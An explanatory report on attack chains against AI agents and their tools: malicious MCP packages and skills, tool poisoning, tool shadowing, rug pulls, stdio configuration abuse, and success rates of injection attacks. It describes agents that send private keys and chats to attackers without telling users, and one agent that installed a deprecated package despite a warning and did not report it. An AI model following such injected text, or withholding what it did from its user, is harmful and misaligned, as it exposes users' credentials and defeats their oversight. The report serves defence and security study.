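# Multi-step attacks on AI agents and their tools: from package install to tool shadowing to lateral movement

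## What is an AI agent's tool ecosystem, and what counts as an attack chain?

An AI agent is a language model running inside a program that lets it call tools and act on other systems for a user. A coding agent, for example, can edit files, run programs, open pull requests and send messages. Most of that ability comes from what the user or an employer installs around the model: packages, tool servers, skills (installable bundles of instructions, often with scripts, that teach an agent a task) and the access tokens that let all of these act on outside services. Together they make up the agent's tool ecosystem, and most of it is code and text written by other people. Attackers exploit these parts, and the more serious attacks combine several weaknesses. For example, a hostile package can lead to a stolen token, which the attacker then uses to get into a second system.

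Much of this software connects through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in November 2024. An MCP server is a local or remote program that offers tools to an agent through the protocol. The release post for the current version (July 2026) puts downloads of MCP's main developer kits at close to half a billion a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Downloads are a poor measure of users because automated builds fetch the same kit repeatedly, but MCP is clearly ordinary infrastructure by now. In its guidance document *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), the US National Security Agency (NSA) calls MCP the de facto standard and warns that its spread has outpaced its security model.

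### One request, from the developer to the mail provider

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to email the release notes to a colleague. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the software that handles this request into three roles. The host is the application the developer types into, such as Cursor or Claude Desktop. It keeps the full conversation, passes text to the model and enforces the user's consent. Inside the host, a separate client manages the connection to each server. The server, in this case, is a small program that stands between the agent and the mail provider. (Usage varies: Willison (2025), in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*, applies the word "client" to the whole application.)

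Some of the work happens before the request. The developer has installed the mail server, typically as a program on their own computer, and a configuration file tells the host how to start it. The developer has also granted it an access token, a string that lets whoever holds it act on a service with the rights attached to it. From there the exchange runs as Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) sets out, with the token and the mail provider filled in for this example:

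1. The client asks the server which tools it has. The server returns a list in which each tool has a name, a description in plain language and a schema of the inputs it expects, such as recipient, subject and body.
2. The host puts these entries into the model's context, the text from which the model generates its next output. Entries from every other connected server go into the same context.
3. The model generates a tool call, which names the sending tool and fills in the arguments.
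4. The host may show the call to the developer and wait for approval.
5. The client passes the call to the server. The server's code attaches the stored token and contacts the mail provider, which receives a valid request from the developer's account.
6. The server returns a result. The host adds it to the context, and the model either answers the developer or generates another call.

The approval prompt is optional because the Model Context Protocol specification says only that a human "should" always be able to deny a tool call, which is a recommendation. The NSA adds that a server the user has already approved can often change its capabilities or data access without triggering a new prompt. Replacing a harmless tool definition with a hostile one in this way is called a rug pull.

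The design also leaves a gap in how it separates servers. It keeps each server from reading the whole conversation or looking into other servers, which is a sound rule for programs, but it doesn't separate the text they supply to the model. Tool descriptions from a weather server and a mail server end up in the same context, so one tool's description can change how the agent uses a different, trusted tool. This is called tool shadowing.

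### What an attacker can change or steal

| Part | Its job in the email request | What an attacker gets from it |
|---|---|---|
| Package | Brings the server's code onto the developer's machine | Code that runs with the developer's rights |
| Configuration file | Tells the host which servers to start or contact | A hostile server that the host loads by itself |
| Tool description | Tells the model what a tool does and how to call it | Influence over which call the model generates, and with which arguments |
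| Tool output | Carries results back into the context, including the text of emails and web pages | A way in for someone who controls no software on the machine |
| Skill | Teaches the agent a task, such as preparing a release | Influence over the model, and often running code as well |
| Access token | Shows the mail provider that the request has authorisation | Use of the account without the agent |

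Tool descriptions are the unfamiliar part of this ecosystem. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from Tencent's Zhuque Lab, points out that the model treats a tool's description as trusted context, so whoever writes the description can steer the model. The server that provides the tool is ordinary code with ordinary flaws, such as passing unchecked input to a command line. The specification requires clients to distrust tool annotations, which are optional properties describing a tool's behaviour, unless they come from a trusted server, but this rule does not explicitly cover descriptions.

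A single request can also involve more than one token. The mail server holds a token for the mail provider, and if the server is remote, the client may have to present another token to reach it. Under the July 2026 revision, MCP no longer has sessions, so a server that must remember something between calls returns a handle, a string that the model passes back later as an argument. According to the MCP specification, on a server without authentication the handle is a bearer token, which gives access to anyone who presents it. Unlike the mail token, which can stay inside the server, a handle has to pass through the model's context.

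### Why a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that the model follows as if it were an instruction. Tool poisoning is prompt injection in which the attacker hides the text in a tool's description or other metadata.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that prompt injection has no equivalent of the fix for SQL injection. In SQL injection, a visitor to a website types database commands into a form and the database runs them. Developers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which keeps the command separate from the visitor's input so that the database engine never interprets the input as a command. A language model receives one run of text and predicts what comes next, so there is nowhere to make that separation.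 If a recruiter's system scores CVs and a candidate hides a line in the CV asking for approval, that line reaches the model in the same stream as the recruiter's instructions.

Developers try to mark the boundary by wrapping each piece of text in role markers, which label it as coming from the developer, the user, the model or a tool, and by training the model to give tool text no authority. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured how closely the model's internal activations follow these markers. The researchers wrapped identical web text in each kind of marker and trained a simple classifier to recover the marker from the activations. Because the text was identical, the classifier could learn only the markers' effects. On a real conversation, however, its results followed the style of the text rather than the markers. In one case study with OpenAI's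 open model gpt-oss-20b, passages written like a model's private reasoning scored 85% as reasoning under the correct markers, 83% with no markers, and 85% when the researchers labelled the entire conversation as user text.

The same confusion is also visible in agents' behaviour. The researchers gave an agent a command line, a local file of secrets and a web page to summarise, and hid an instruction in the page to upload the file. A plain instruction succeeded in 0–2% of attempts on most models and 26% on the weakest. When the page also contained forged reasoning in the model's own style, success rose to between 56% and 70%. Rewording the forged reasoning to remove that style while keeping its argument cut average success from 61% to 10%. The effect also appeared without forged reasoning. Across 1,000 attempts with standard injections, success rose from 2% where the classifier measured the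 least role confusion to 70% where it measured the most.

These results all come from models released in 2025, so the percentages are no guide to the rates for current models. The low figures for plain injections show that training helps and that models don't obey everything they read. But resistance depends heavily on phrasing, which the attacker chooses. David C writes that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be. He prefers to treat the model as a confused deputy, the security term for a privileged program that a less privileged party tricks into using its privileges. On that view, the possible damage depends on which tools and tokens the agent holds.

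### When separate weaknesses become a chain

A successful prompt injection only changes what the model writes. To do harm, the attacker also needs a tool that acts on the output, and often an access token with broad permissions. This is why attacks on agents tend to have several steps.

An attack chain is a sequence of steps in which each makes the next possible or more harmful. In *SoK*, a survey of the attack surface of AI agents, Dehghantanha (2026) draws these sequences as a graph whose nodes are stages of the agent's work and whose arrows are causal links, each labeled with the attacker's technique and the precondition it needs. In one scenario, a coding assistant browses for popular projects and sets one up locally. An attacker has planted an instruction in a project's README file. The assistant retrieves the file, the model generates a command from it, and the command-line tool runs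 a hostile program. The attack works only if the planted text reaches the context intact, the model follows it, and the tool accepts the command unchecked.

The preconditions also separate a chain from a list of unrelated flaws. An audit might find a command-injection flaw in a weather server, a mail token with rights over the whole account, and no logging. The first two form a chain if the weather server runs on the machine that stores the mail token, because the flaw then lets an attacker run code that can read the token. If the token is on another machine that the weather server cannot reach, there is no chain, however serious each flaw is. The missing logging is not a step in either case, though it may let an attack run longer before anyone notices.

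A step in an attack chain may not look like a flaw. *ChainWatch* (Narayan, Jyoti and Singh, 2026), which proposes a detector not yet tested as a working system, gives the example of a banking agent that reads a balance, lists the payees, adds a payee and makes a transfer. A filter that inspects one call at a time finds four permitted operations. The fraud lies in the combination of the last two calls, since the third adds the payee that the fourth pays.

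### Four steps, in no fixed order

A full-length chain through an agent's tools has four steps:

- Install. A hostile package, server or skill gets onto the machine or into the agent's configuration. The attacker now has running code, or text in the model's context, or both.
- Misdirection through tool text. A description or an output leads the model to generate a call that the user never asked for, and the call runs with the user's rights. It might read a file that contains credentials.
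- Token theft. The attacker copies a token and no longer needs the agent to use the account.
- Lateral movement. The attacker goes from the first compromised agent or machine to other agents, accounts or systems.

The term "lateral movement" comes from conventional network security. MITRE, whose ATT&CK catalogue classifies attackers' methods, uses it for the techniques by which adversaries "enter and control remote systems on a network", and notes that using legitimate credentials may be stealthier. For software developers, the most consequential destination is often a continuous-integration (CI) system, which builds, tests and publishes software automatically and usually holds publishing credentials. An attacker with those credentials can release a hostile version of a package that other people already trust, and the first step of the attack then repeats on their machines.

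Real attacks skip, repeat and reorder these steps. A hostile package can read token files directly, without involving a language model. In a case that Narayan and colleagues retell, an attacker plants instructions in a public issue on GitHub, the code-hosting service, and a developer's agent copies private code into a public pull request. The agent's own access is broad enough that the attacker doesn't need to get anything hostile installed or copy a token. In another case they cite, documented by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, misdirection came before installation. An injection caused GitHub Copilot to write a malicious entry into the configuration of a second agent, Claude Code, which loaded it at its next start. Some researchers divide attacks into more than four stages.

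### Observed, demonstrated, tested

The evidence for these steps falls into three grades of strength. An observed attack is one that investigators have seen in real use, such as a hostile package found on the machines of developers who installed it. A demonstrated attack is one that researchers have carried out on a real product. For example, Willison and the NSA both recount how the security firm Invariant Labs showed that a malicious server could make an agent leak a user's WhatsApp messages through a separate, trusted WhatsApp server. A tested attack has run only in an environment built for measurement, like the web page and secrets file that Ye and colleagues used.

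An observed case shows that someone found the attack worth the effort, although the public account may leave out how parts of it worked. A demonstration shows that the attack was possible on one product in one configuration, but not how often it occurs. Success rates come from tests and depend on the models, tasks and attack texts that the researchers chose.

Published lists often don't separate the grades of evidence. The NSA describes its examples as risks "identified and/or exploited in the real world" and includes the WhatsApp demonstration, so a method's presence on the list does not mean that a criminal has used it. Similarly, if investigators have observed a token theft and researchers have demonstrated a misdirection that could lead to it, the full chain is plausible, but nobody has observed it from end to end.

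## How does hostile code or a hostile tool get installed?

Most of what an agent uses comes from public registries, mainly npm for JavaScript packages and PyPI for Python. Anyone can publish to either. A local MCP server is usually a package from one of them, and once the host starts it, it runs as an ordinary process that can read any file the user can. According to the Model Context Protocol's security policy, the client starts the server as a local subprocess, and both might run with equivalent privileges.

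Hostile or unsafe code can get installed by six routes. When the code runs matters as much as the route, because an install-time check can't catch code that arrives in a later update or runs only when the agent opens a certain file.

| Route | What runs | When | With whose rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookalike name | The package's own code | At install, or when the user first starts the program | The user who installed it |
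| Publisher turns hostile | A new version of a server already in use | Each time the agent calls the tool | The user's, plus those of any token the server holds |
| Hijacked publishing account | A release that the real maintainers never made | At install, at import or when the agent starts | Those of the user or build system that took the update |
| Cloned skill that later changes | Instructions to the model, then a program that the agent fetches | When the agent opens the relevant file | The agent's, which are usually the user's |
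| Agent picks the package | Abandoned code with unpatched flaws | From the next server start, with harm only if someone exploits a flaw | The user's |
| Configuration entry | Whatever command the entry contains | When the host loads the entry | Those of the account running the host, which may be a company's server |

### Lookalike names

In typosquatting, an attacker publishes a package under a name that people mistype or mistake for the real one. New agent products are good targets because many of their users are first-time installers who don't know the official package name.

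*GhostClaw Unmasked* (Palas, 2026) describes an npm package labelled as an installer for OpenClaw, an agent application with broad access to its user's computer and links to WhatsApp, Slack and other messaging services. The package displayed a convincing installation and then asked for the user's system password. According to ThaiCERT's *Malicious npm Package “OpenClaw” Distributes GhostLoader Malware to Steal Sensitive Data* (2026), the request imitated a prompt from iCloud Keychain, Apple's password store, and the package had more than 180 downloads within a week of its upload. Code running under a user's account can copy key files without a password, but it needs the password to decrypt the Keychain. The package also installed a remote-access program, so uninstalling the package alone would not have ended the intrusion.

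A lookalike lasts longer if it does the job its name promises.

### postmark-mcp: a working server with one extra line

Postmark is a service that sends email for other companies' software. It kept an official MCP server on GitHub but, as Postmark later confirmed, had never published it on npm, so the name was free there. In September 2025 a developer copied the official code and published it on npm as postmark-mcp. Versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16 added one line that blind-copied an outside address on every email the server sent.

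The security firm Koi found the change when its scanner flagged the new version. Koi linked the receiving address to another of the developer's side projects and wrote to him for an explanation. He didn't answer, but he deleted the package from npm. The deletion didn't affect copies people had already installed, which kept forwarding mail.

People using the server were unlikely to notice that line because it ran after the approval step. In the email request traced in the previous section, the host shows the call to the developer before passing it to the server, whose own code then added the blind copy. Even a developer who read every approval prompt carefully would have seen the right recipient, subject and text. The model received an ordinary success message, and Postmark received a valid request with its customer's own token. The attack needed no prompt injection, software flaw or stolen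 token. Because password resets and keys sent by email could open other accounts, Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package, versions >=1.0.16* (2025) tells users to replace any credential they ever sent through the server.

The Hacker News dates the first upload to 15 September 2025 and the hostile version to 17 September, so the fifteen clean versions span two days. That doesn't support Koi's account of slowly earned trust, in which a tool can be legitimate "for months" before it turns hostile. Koi also wonders whether an honest developer fell on hard times or took an offer. Two days is short for a change of heart, and the copied name and code fit a plan made in advance, but no one has established his motive. The case therefore belongs partly under lookalike names, but it also documents a rug pull delivered through an ordinary update.

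The download figures also differ. Koi gives 1,500 downloads "every single week", while The Hacker News gives 1,643 in total. Both counts can be right because the package was available only briefly. Snyk's advisory appeared on 26 September, eleven days after the upload, so one week's downloads would make up nearly all of the total. Consistent with this, a press report reposted by Digitpatrox says the hostile version was available for a week and downloaded around 1,500 times. Koi mistakenly treated a single week's count as a steady rate.

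Both figures count downloads, which may include repeat and automated ones, so neither gives the number of victims. Some of the 1,643 may also have come before version 1.0.16. Koi reached its widely repeated figure of 300 organisations by assuming that 20% of the 1,500 downloads were in active use, each by a different organisation. It then assumed 10 to 50 emails a day from each, which gives 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day. Koi calls this a guess. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* starts the same calculation from 15,000 users, which at 20% would give 3,000 organisations, so the extra zero is probably a mistake. Koi names no affected organisation, and Postmark and Snyk give no number of their own. The hostile package is an observed attack, and anyone who sent mail through it was exposed, but the number of people who did so is unknown.

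### Hijacked publishing accounts

In September 2026 an attacker published hostile releases of two packages from MemTensor, which makes a popular memory system for language models and agents. Three versions of its OpenClaw plugin on npm (0.1.21, 0.1.23 and 0.1.25) and one version of its Python package on PyPI (2.0.34) contained a program that steals credentials on Linux, macOS and Windows. SC Media reported these findings from an analysis by Socket, a firm that monitors package registries.

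The npm releases came from an account that had published genuine versions before. But they lacked the field that normally records each release's source commit, which meant they had not gone through the project's usual CI workflow. Socket took this as a sign that someone had compromised the account. The inference is reasonable, but it doesn't explain how the attacker got in.

The Python package started the malware as soon as any program imported the package. The plugin started it along with OpenClaw's gateway, the long-running process at the centre of the application, and again at every memory recall, which happens when the user submits a prompt. If a user stopped the malicious process without removing the plugin, their next prompt would start it again. The plugin also exposed users' prompts to the attacker, including any passwords or keys pasted into them.

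The malware's targets included publishing credentials for npm and PyPI. Socket read the program without running it and found text related to encoding package manifests and installing repository files. Socket concluded that the malware may be able to republish other packages with stolen tokens. This suggests that it could spread, but nobody has reported seeing it do so.

An attacker with a publishing token can carry out an attack without malware. CSO Online (2026) describes how an attacker used a compromised npm token to release an update of Cline, a coding agent. The update included a script that npm ran automatically at the end of the installation to install OpenClaw. The update was live for eight hours. OpenClaw isn't malicious in itself, but people who wanted a routine update also got a second agent with broad access to their system.

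These updates reach even users who chose the package carefully. Staying on a known version helps. Version 1.0.15 of postmark-mcp had no blind copy, and Socket advises MemTensor's users to stay on 0.1.20 and 2.0.33. But the packages that a fixed version depends on can still change.

### Skills that change after they become popular

An attacker can put hostile instructions in a skill, where scanners for hostile code may not look. A July 2026 campaign shows the difference between hostile instructions and hostile code because the same attacker tried both. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs the campaign from repository histories, archived pages, and runs of the skills on a test agent.

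The attacker chose Paperclip and Browser Use, two popular AI tools, and set up lookalike organisations for both on GitHub. The Paperclip clone went through these stages:

1. On 2 July the attacker registered a lookalike domain and copied Paperclip's entire source code, including the helpful skills that come with it.
2. By 5 July the copied skills were collecting installs on skills.sh, a public skill registry run by the web-hosting company Vercel. Their text was still identical to the original.
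3. On 6 July hostile code entered the server program in the same repository. The skills remained clean.
4. On 11 July the attacker added a setup guide to seven places in the repository. It told agents to download a program from the attacker's server and run it. That day the family reached eighth place on the registry's 24-hour trending list.
5. On 30 July the attacker added a script that started the malware automatically when someone installed the cloned project.
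6. On 2 August Vercel and GitHub removed the listings and repositories, within twelve hours of Zenity's report.

Anyone who reviewed the skills in the first week would have approved harmless text. The listing kept its name and install count when the content changed.

Someone who read the main skill file after 11 July might still have missed the attack. Skill authors often split their instructions into small files that the agent opens only when it needs them, which keeps the model's context short. The attacker left the main files describing legitimate tasks and put the hostile step in the setup guide, which the agent would open only if Paperclip was missing. Other skills in the family directed the agent to the one that contained the guide. In the guide, the attacker called their own copy the "only supported" installation and warned against the genuine npm package. The agent followed what looked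 like documentation and, with the user's rights, ran a program that the attacker could replace at any time.

That program searched for credentials and sent back what it found. On macOS and Linux, it checked 127 locations, including those that store SSH keys, cloud and database credentials, publishing tokens and coding agent configurations.

The attacker also put related malware into two ordinary Python packages. Security researchers spotted the first on PyPI in under two hours and the second within an hour. The skills carried hostile instructions for three weeks and were trending for much of that time.

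By August the registry showed more than 1.7 million installs across the family. Zenity warns that this is not a count of unique users, because it adds up installs of several skills, many of which shared a repository and referred to one another. Individual skills repeatedly showed counts near 300,000. If people generally installed the whole family at once, the total would represent roughly 300,000 installations, an unknown number of them repeats or automated runs. The setup guide also had no effect until the agent opened it. Zenity confirmed that the attacker's server was delivering the program and that the program collected credentials in Zenity's test runs, but doesn't know how many real users lost any.

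Koi's *clawhavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* describes an audit of all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub, a registry for OpenClaw skills. Koi classed 341 of them, about 12%, as malicious and attributed 335 of those to what appeared to be one campaign. The 12% figure shows how easily one attacker can add many malicious skills to a young registry, but it is a poor estimate of the share of skill authors who are hostile. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, Zenity also found hundreds of empty names that someone had reserved, apparently for later use.

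### Agents that choose the package themselves

In all these cases, a person chose the package or skill, even if only by accepting an update. Developers increasingly leave that choice to the agent. For example, a developer might ask a coding agent to "set up a GitHub MCP", and the model has to come up with a package name.

Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* reports that Glow Labs, a security company's research group, studied transcripts of real coding sessions in which agents installed deprecated MCP servers. In 98% of the sessions, the agent appears to have supplied the server's name from the model's training data, and in the other 2% the user had asked for the old package by name. In one session, the agent chose an older Anthropic reference server, whose repository says that no security updates are coming, instead of the server that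 GitHub itself maintains. The pattern appeared in several products, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex CLI, and with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

Glow Labs examined only sessions in which an agent installed or suggested a deprecated server, so the 98% describes where the server's name came from in those sessions. It doesn't measure how often agents make this mistake, which would require a sample that includes sessions where they chose well. The article doesn't give the number of sessions. The attribution to training data is also an inference from the transcripts, though a sensible one when neither the user nor a search had supplied the name.

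The code in these servers is unsafe rather than hostile, because nobody planted it. Glow Labs found four serious flaws in the servers. The worst is in one that lets an agent control a web browser. A prompt injection can make that server start any program on the machine instead of the browser, and the developer's approval of web browsing also covers the attacker's program. The maintainers closed the report as out of scope because they had archived the code in May 2025. Help Net Security reports no known exploitation. An attacker would still need to get text in front of the model, so the flaw provides only one step of an attack chain.

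The packages are still heavily used. Glow Labs counted more than 17.3 million npm downloads of deprecated servers since July 2025, though the number of downloads is not the number of users. npm doesn't let owners withdraw a package this popular. They can attach a deprecation warning, but the package still installs, and an agent may ignore the warning. In one session, the agent looked the package up, received the warning, installed it anyway and never told the user.

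### Configuration entries that run commands

An attacker can also run hostile code without a package. To start a local server, a host runs a command, with its arguments, from a configuration entry. The host and server then communicate through the server's standard input and output, so the MCP specification calls this method stdio. The method doesn't restrict the command to MCP servers. If the entry names another program, the host still runs it, and reports an error only afterwards, when no server has answered.

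OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, published in April 2026, calls this a critical and systemic vulnerability "at the core" of MCP. The firm demonstrated the attacks, rather than observing them in the wild, by running commands on six live production platforms. It made more than thirty disclosures to software makers. Three of the ten affected products it listed had a patch.

An attacker needs a way to write the entry, and OX Security found several. LangFlow, IBM's tool for building AI applications, accepted MCP configuration from visitors who had not logged in, and OX found more than 915 copies of it open to the internet. Letta, a platform for agents with memory, offered only remote servers in its menus, but its own server still accepted a local command if someone altered the request in transit. In both cases the command ran on the platform's machine with the platform's permissions.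 In Windsurf, a code editor, a hidden instruction in a web page led the agent to add a hostile entry to the editor's configuration file, and the editor loaded the entry immediately.

Anthropic rejected the finding. According to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, Anthropic replied that the launch behaviour is an explicit part of stdio servers and that the design represents "a secure default". ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* quotes Anthropic as also arguing that the attack "requires explicit user permission for the file change". LangChain, whose widely used library passes such entries along, said that application developers are responsible for validating untrusted input.

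The permission argument works for a program that runs on the user's own computer, shows the change and waits for approval. Cursor's makers similarly answered that the user must click to accept an edit to the configuration file. The argument doesn't work for LangFlow, where the attacker submits the entry and the machine's owner never sees a request. It also doesn't apply to Windsurf as OX tested it, because the editor changed the file without showing the user what would change. OX calls the Windsurf attack "zero-click", which is somewhat overstated because the victim first has to visit the attacker's site and copy a prompt from it.

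OX's claim about the core of MCP is also too broad. In its own example of bad practice, an application passes a visitor's text directly to the function that launches servers. Its example of intended use has a fixed command and no such hole. Smimite makes this objection in *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory*, after auditing his own company's MCP server. The products OX lists are hosts and orchestrators that let untrusted input reach the launcher, whereas his server launches nothing and so has no field to attack. He still considers the pattern realistic and high in impact. OX also cites 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances, but the first figure counts downloads of software that is safe when developers use it as intended, and the second is an upper estimate. The confirmed count, according to flyingpenguin, is 7,374 public servers.

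So the launcher works as designed, and the flaw in each case is in the application around it. Cantina's *mcp stdio code execution risk* notes that the MCP project's guidance already treats local server setup as a code-execution risk that calls for explicit consent, transparency and sandboxing. According to ITPro, Anthropic updated its security policy after OX's report to advise caution with stdio and to place responsibility on developers. OX replies that tens of thousands of developers can't each be expected to discover the danger. Its list supports that view, since so many separate teams made the same mistake, and a safer default would have caused careful developers little inconvenience.

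How well a safer default would work depends on its form. OX proposed that developers fix the permitted commands in advance and let users choose among them, or at least set a flag that marks arbitrary commands as dangerous. It also said that a command allowlist in the official developer kits would protect every project built on them. But its work on Flowise, another tool for building AI applications, shows how a loose allowlist fails. Flowise's makers knew of the risk, allowed only certain commands and stripped special characters. One permitted command was npx, npm's tool for fetching a package and running it immediately, and OX got around the filter with one of npx's options. Many ordinary MCP servers start through npx, but an allowlist that includes it without restricting its arguments permits any package on npm. Fixing the full command, including its arguments, would close that gap.

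A fixed command doesn't protect users from a hostile server that they choose to run. OX submitted a hostile test entry to eleven MCP registries, and nine accepted it.

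## How can one tool's description change the use of another?

Because all tool descriptions share one context, someone who writes a hostile server can influence calls to someone else's tools. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) describes tool poisoning, tool shadowing and rug pulls, three techniques that exploit this. Some writers also use "shadowing" to mean registering a duplicate tool name, which is a different technique.

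| Technique | What the attacker does | Which tool runs | What a reviewer could notice at installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool poisoning, basic form | Hides an instruction in a tool's own description | Usually the hostile tool | The instruction, if the host displays the full description |
| Tool shadowing | Hides a rule about someone else's tool in the description | The trusted tool, with arguments the attacker chose | The rule, if the host displays the full description |
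| Rug pull | Replaces a harmless definition or version after approval | Either | Nothing |
| Duplicate name | Gives a hostile tool the same name as a trusted one | The hostile tool, in place of the trusted one | The repeated name |

### Poisoning, shadowing and rug pulls

Invariant Labs tested the basic form of this attack on the code editor Cursor. The researchers built a tool that adds two numbers but also takes a third, free-text input. They hid an instruction in the tool's description for the agent to read Cursor's configuration file and the user's private SSH key, which can give access to other machines, and to pass their contents in the third input. When the user asked for a sum, the agent read the files and sent their contents to the hostile server. Cursor asked for confirmation first, but its dialog didn't display the full input, so the user couldn't see the key.

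To demonstrate shadowing, the researchers connected a second, trusted server that could send email. They rewrote the adding tool's description, claiming that all email had to go to a particular address while that tool was present. When the user asked the agent to email a named person, the agent sent the message to the attacker instead. The attack didn't require the agent to call the adding tool. The agent didn't mention the new recipient in its replies, so the change was visible only in the arguments of the email call.

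In a rug pull, an attacker changes a tool after users have come to trust it. The attacker can poison the tool's description or, as in the postmark-mcp case, change its code. An attacker who expects no review can publish the poisoned description from the start.

### Why a trusted tool follows a stranger's rule

In the email request traced earlier, the model fills in the recipient field using everything in its context, including the user's request, the mail server's description of its own tool, and anything another server's author has written about that tool. MCP has no rule against other servers describing how to send mail.

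The model can't safely ignore every description that mentions another tool, because harmless ones do so too. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) tested a simple scanner on 125 harmless descriptions from ten public servers. The scanner wrongly flagged nine, six of which named a sibling tool, for example to recommend it for a different kind of file.

Once the model has generated the altered call, every other part of the system works as designed. Sandboxing the hostile server doesn't help, as Invariant Labs points out, because the server only has to supply a description and needs no access to files or the mail account. A log of tool calls would list only trusted tools.

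The user has one chance to stop a shadowing attack, when the host asks them to approve the tool call. Shadowing changes the arguments before this step, so the false recipient appears in the approval prompt if the host displays it properly. By contrast, postmark-mcp added its hidden copy after approval, so the prompt didn't show it.

In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) moved attack texts written for tool outputs into tool descriptions, where almost none succeeded. They argue that a bare command in a description fails because nothing triggers it. The descriptions that worked tied the command to something the user was likely to ask for and gave a plausible reason for it, such as a security check. To the model, such a description resembles ordinary documentation about the order in which to use tools.

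### Duplicate names are a different problem

Willison quotes a definition by Elena Cross in which shadowing means that a malicious server "can override or intercept calls made to a trusted one". An attacker can intercept calls by registering a tool under the same name as a trusted tool. If the software matches a call to the attacker's tool, the call goes to the attacker's server and the trusted server never receives it. This can happen even when the model makes the call correctly and follows no hostile instruction.

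Ordinary software can detect when a tool reuses a trusted tool's name. Shaikh and Montaruli tested twelve set-ups for building agents, eleven of them frameworks, which are libraries that connect a model to its tools. One framework, Pydantic AI, refuses to register two tools with the same name. Of the study's 45 attack scenarios, 14 reused a trusted tool's name, and Pydantic AI blocked those before any model was involved. This check doesn't stop shadowing in the strict sense, where the two tools have different names and the user's own request leads the model to call the trusted one.

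### The WhatsApp demonstration

Six days after its first report, the firm combined shadowing with a rug pull. Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack that sends a user's messages out through the user's own WhatsApp account:

1. The user connects Cursor to a trusted WhatsApp server, which lets the agent list chats and send messages.
2. The user also installs a server that offers a fact of the day. Its description is harmless, and the user approves it.
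3. The second time this server starts, it supplies a new description under the same tool name. Cursor doesn't announce the change.
4. In the new description, the attacker claims that WhatsApp messages have to go through a relay number. The model is to put the real recipient and the latest chat list in the message body, supposedly so that the relay can check who the user is. The attacker adds that messages will otherwise fail and that the user need not hear about any of this.
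5. The user asks the agent to send a message. The model calls the trusted sending tool, with the attacker's number as the recipient and the chat data after the greeting.
6. Cursor displays the call, and the user approves it.
7. The WhatsApp server sends the message from the user's account.

The fact-of-the-day tool never ran after its description changed, and the stolen data never passed through the attacker's server. WhatsApp's encryption did not protect the data because the attacker was the recipient.

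At step 6 the user saw the name of the sending tool, a phone number and a message that appeared to read "Hi". The number was the attacker's, but people who rely on their contact list may not know a friend's number by sight. The message also contained the chat data, after a long run of spaces that pushed it off the screen. Cursor hid horizontal scrollbars by default, so nothing suggested that there was more to read.

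For the attack to work, the user had to connect both servers to the same agent, approve the hostile one and start it at least twice. The host had to accept a changed description without requesting approval again. The agent also had to have listed the chats earlier in the conversation, because the attacker asked only for the result of a previous listing. Invariant Labs says the attack can take the "entire WhatsApp chat history when in context", which excludes anything the agent hadn't fetched. Finally, the model had to follow the attacker's text, and the user had to approve the call without checking the number or scrolling sideways.

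These conditions are all plausible, and the user does nothing unusual. But the attack was demonstrated on only one product, with no success rate given. Two of the conditions also depend on how the host is designed. Willison argues that hosts can prevent this kind of rug pull by showing users the original tool descriptions and alerting them to any change, which a host can detect by storing a hash of each approved definition. Displaying the whole message would have let the user see the stolen data.

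Two days later, Invariant Labs added a version that needed no hostile server. The attacker sent the victim a WhatsApp message containing similar instructions, which reached the model when the agent listed the chats. The agent then leaked the user's contacts. This is prompt injection through a tool's output, so checking tool descriptions would not have stopped it. It was somewhat harder to carry out because the researchers had to rework the first text to look like part of the data around it. They suggest that models may give tool outputs less authority than descriptions, but they didn't test this.

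### How often models follow poisoned descriptions

Wang and colleagues published the first large test in August 2025. They took 353 real tools from 45 MCP servers, added poisoned tools to the lists, and gave ordinary requests to models in 20 configurations. The attackers' goals included leaking private data and redirecting messages. The attacks succeeded in 36.5% of valid responses on average, and in 72.8% for the most susceptible model, OpenAI's o1-mini. The highest refusal rate, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was below 3%.

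MCPTox is also the best early evidence on shadowing. The paper's abstract gives 1,348 test cases, but its counts by type add up to 1,497. Of these, 725 are shadowing in the strict sense, where the user asks for a trusted tool and the hostile description changes the arguments passed to it. In the other cases, the description leads the agent to make a different call to a trusted tool, such as reading a key file when the user wanted to create a document. The 36.5% average covers both kinds and counts only the calls that the models generated, since the researchers didn't execute them.

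An attacker can also have a model write the descriptions. Li, Wang and colleagues published such a system in *MCP-ITP* (January 2026). One model writes a poisoned description, a second checks whether it looks malicious, a third tests whether it works, and the first revises it. The researchers used the 548 MCPTox cases in which the user's request triggers a call to a different, trusted tool and the poisoned tool is not used.

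The paper's abstract reports attack success rates of up to 84.2% and detection rates as low as 0.3%. Both match the detailed results, but they are the attacker's best values from separate measurements. The 84.2% is for GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI model on which handwritten descriptions succeeded 48.2% of the time. The average success rate across all twelve configurations was about 53%, compared with 37% for handwritten descriptions. The lowest was 7.4%, for the small model Qwen3-8b with reasoning off, and turning reasoning on raised it to 40.5%.

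The 0.3% detection rate comes from one scanner, Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, running on one model. A second detector running on the same model caught 22.0% of the optimised tools. AI-Infra-Guard was also a weak test, because on o1-mini it caught only 17.2% of even the handwritten tools. The second detector is more informative because it caught 77.4% of the handwritten tools on o1-mini. Optimisation cut that rate to 31.4%.

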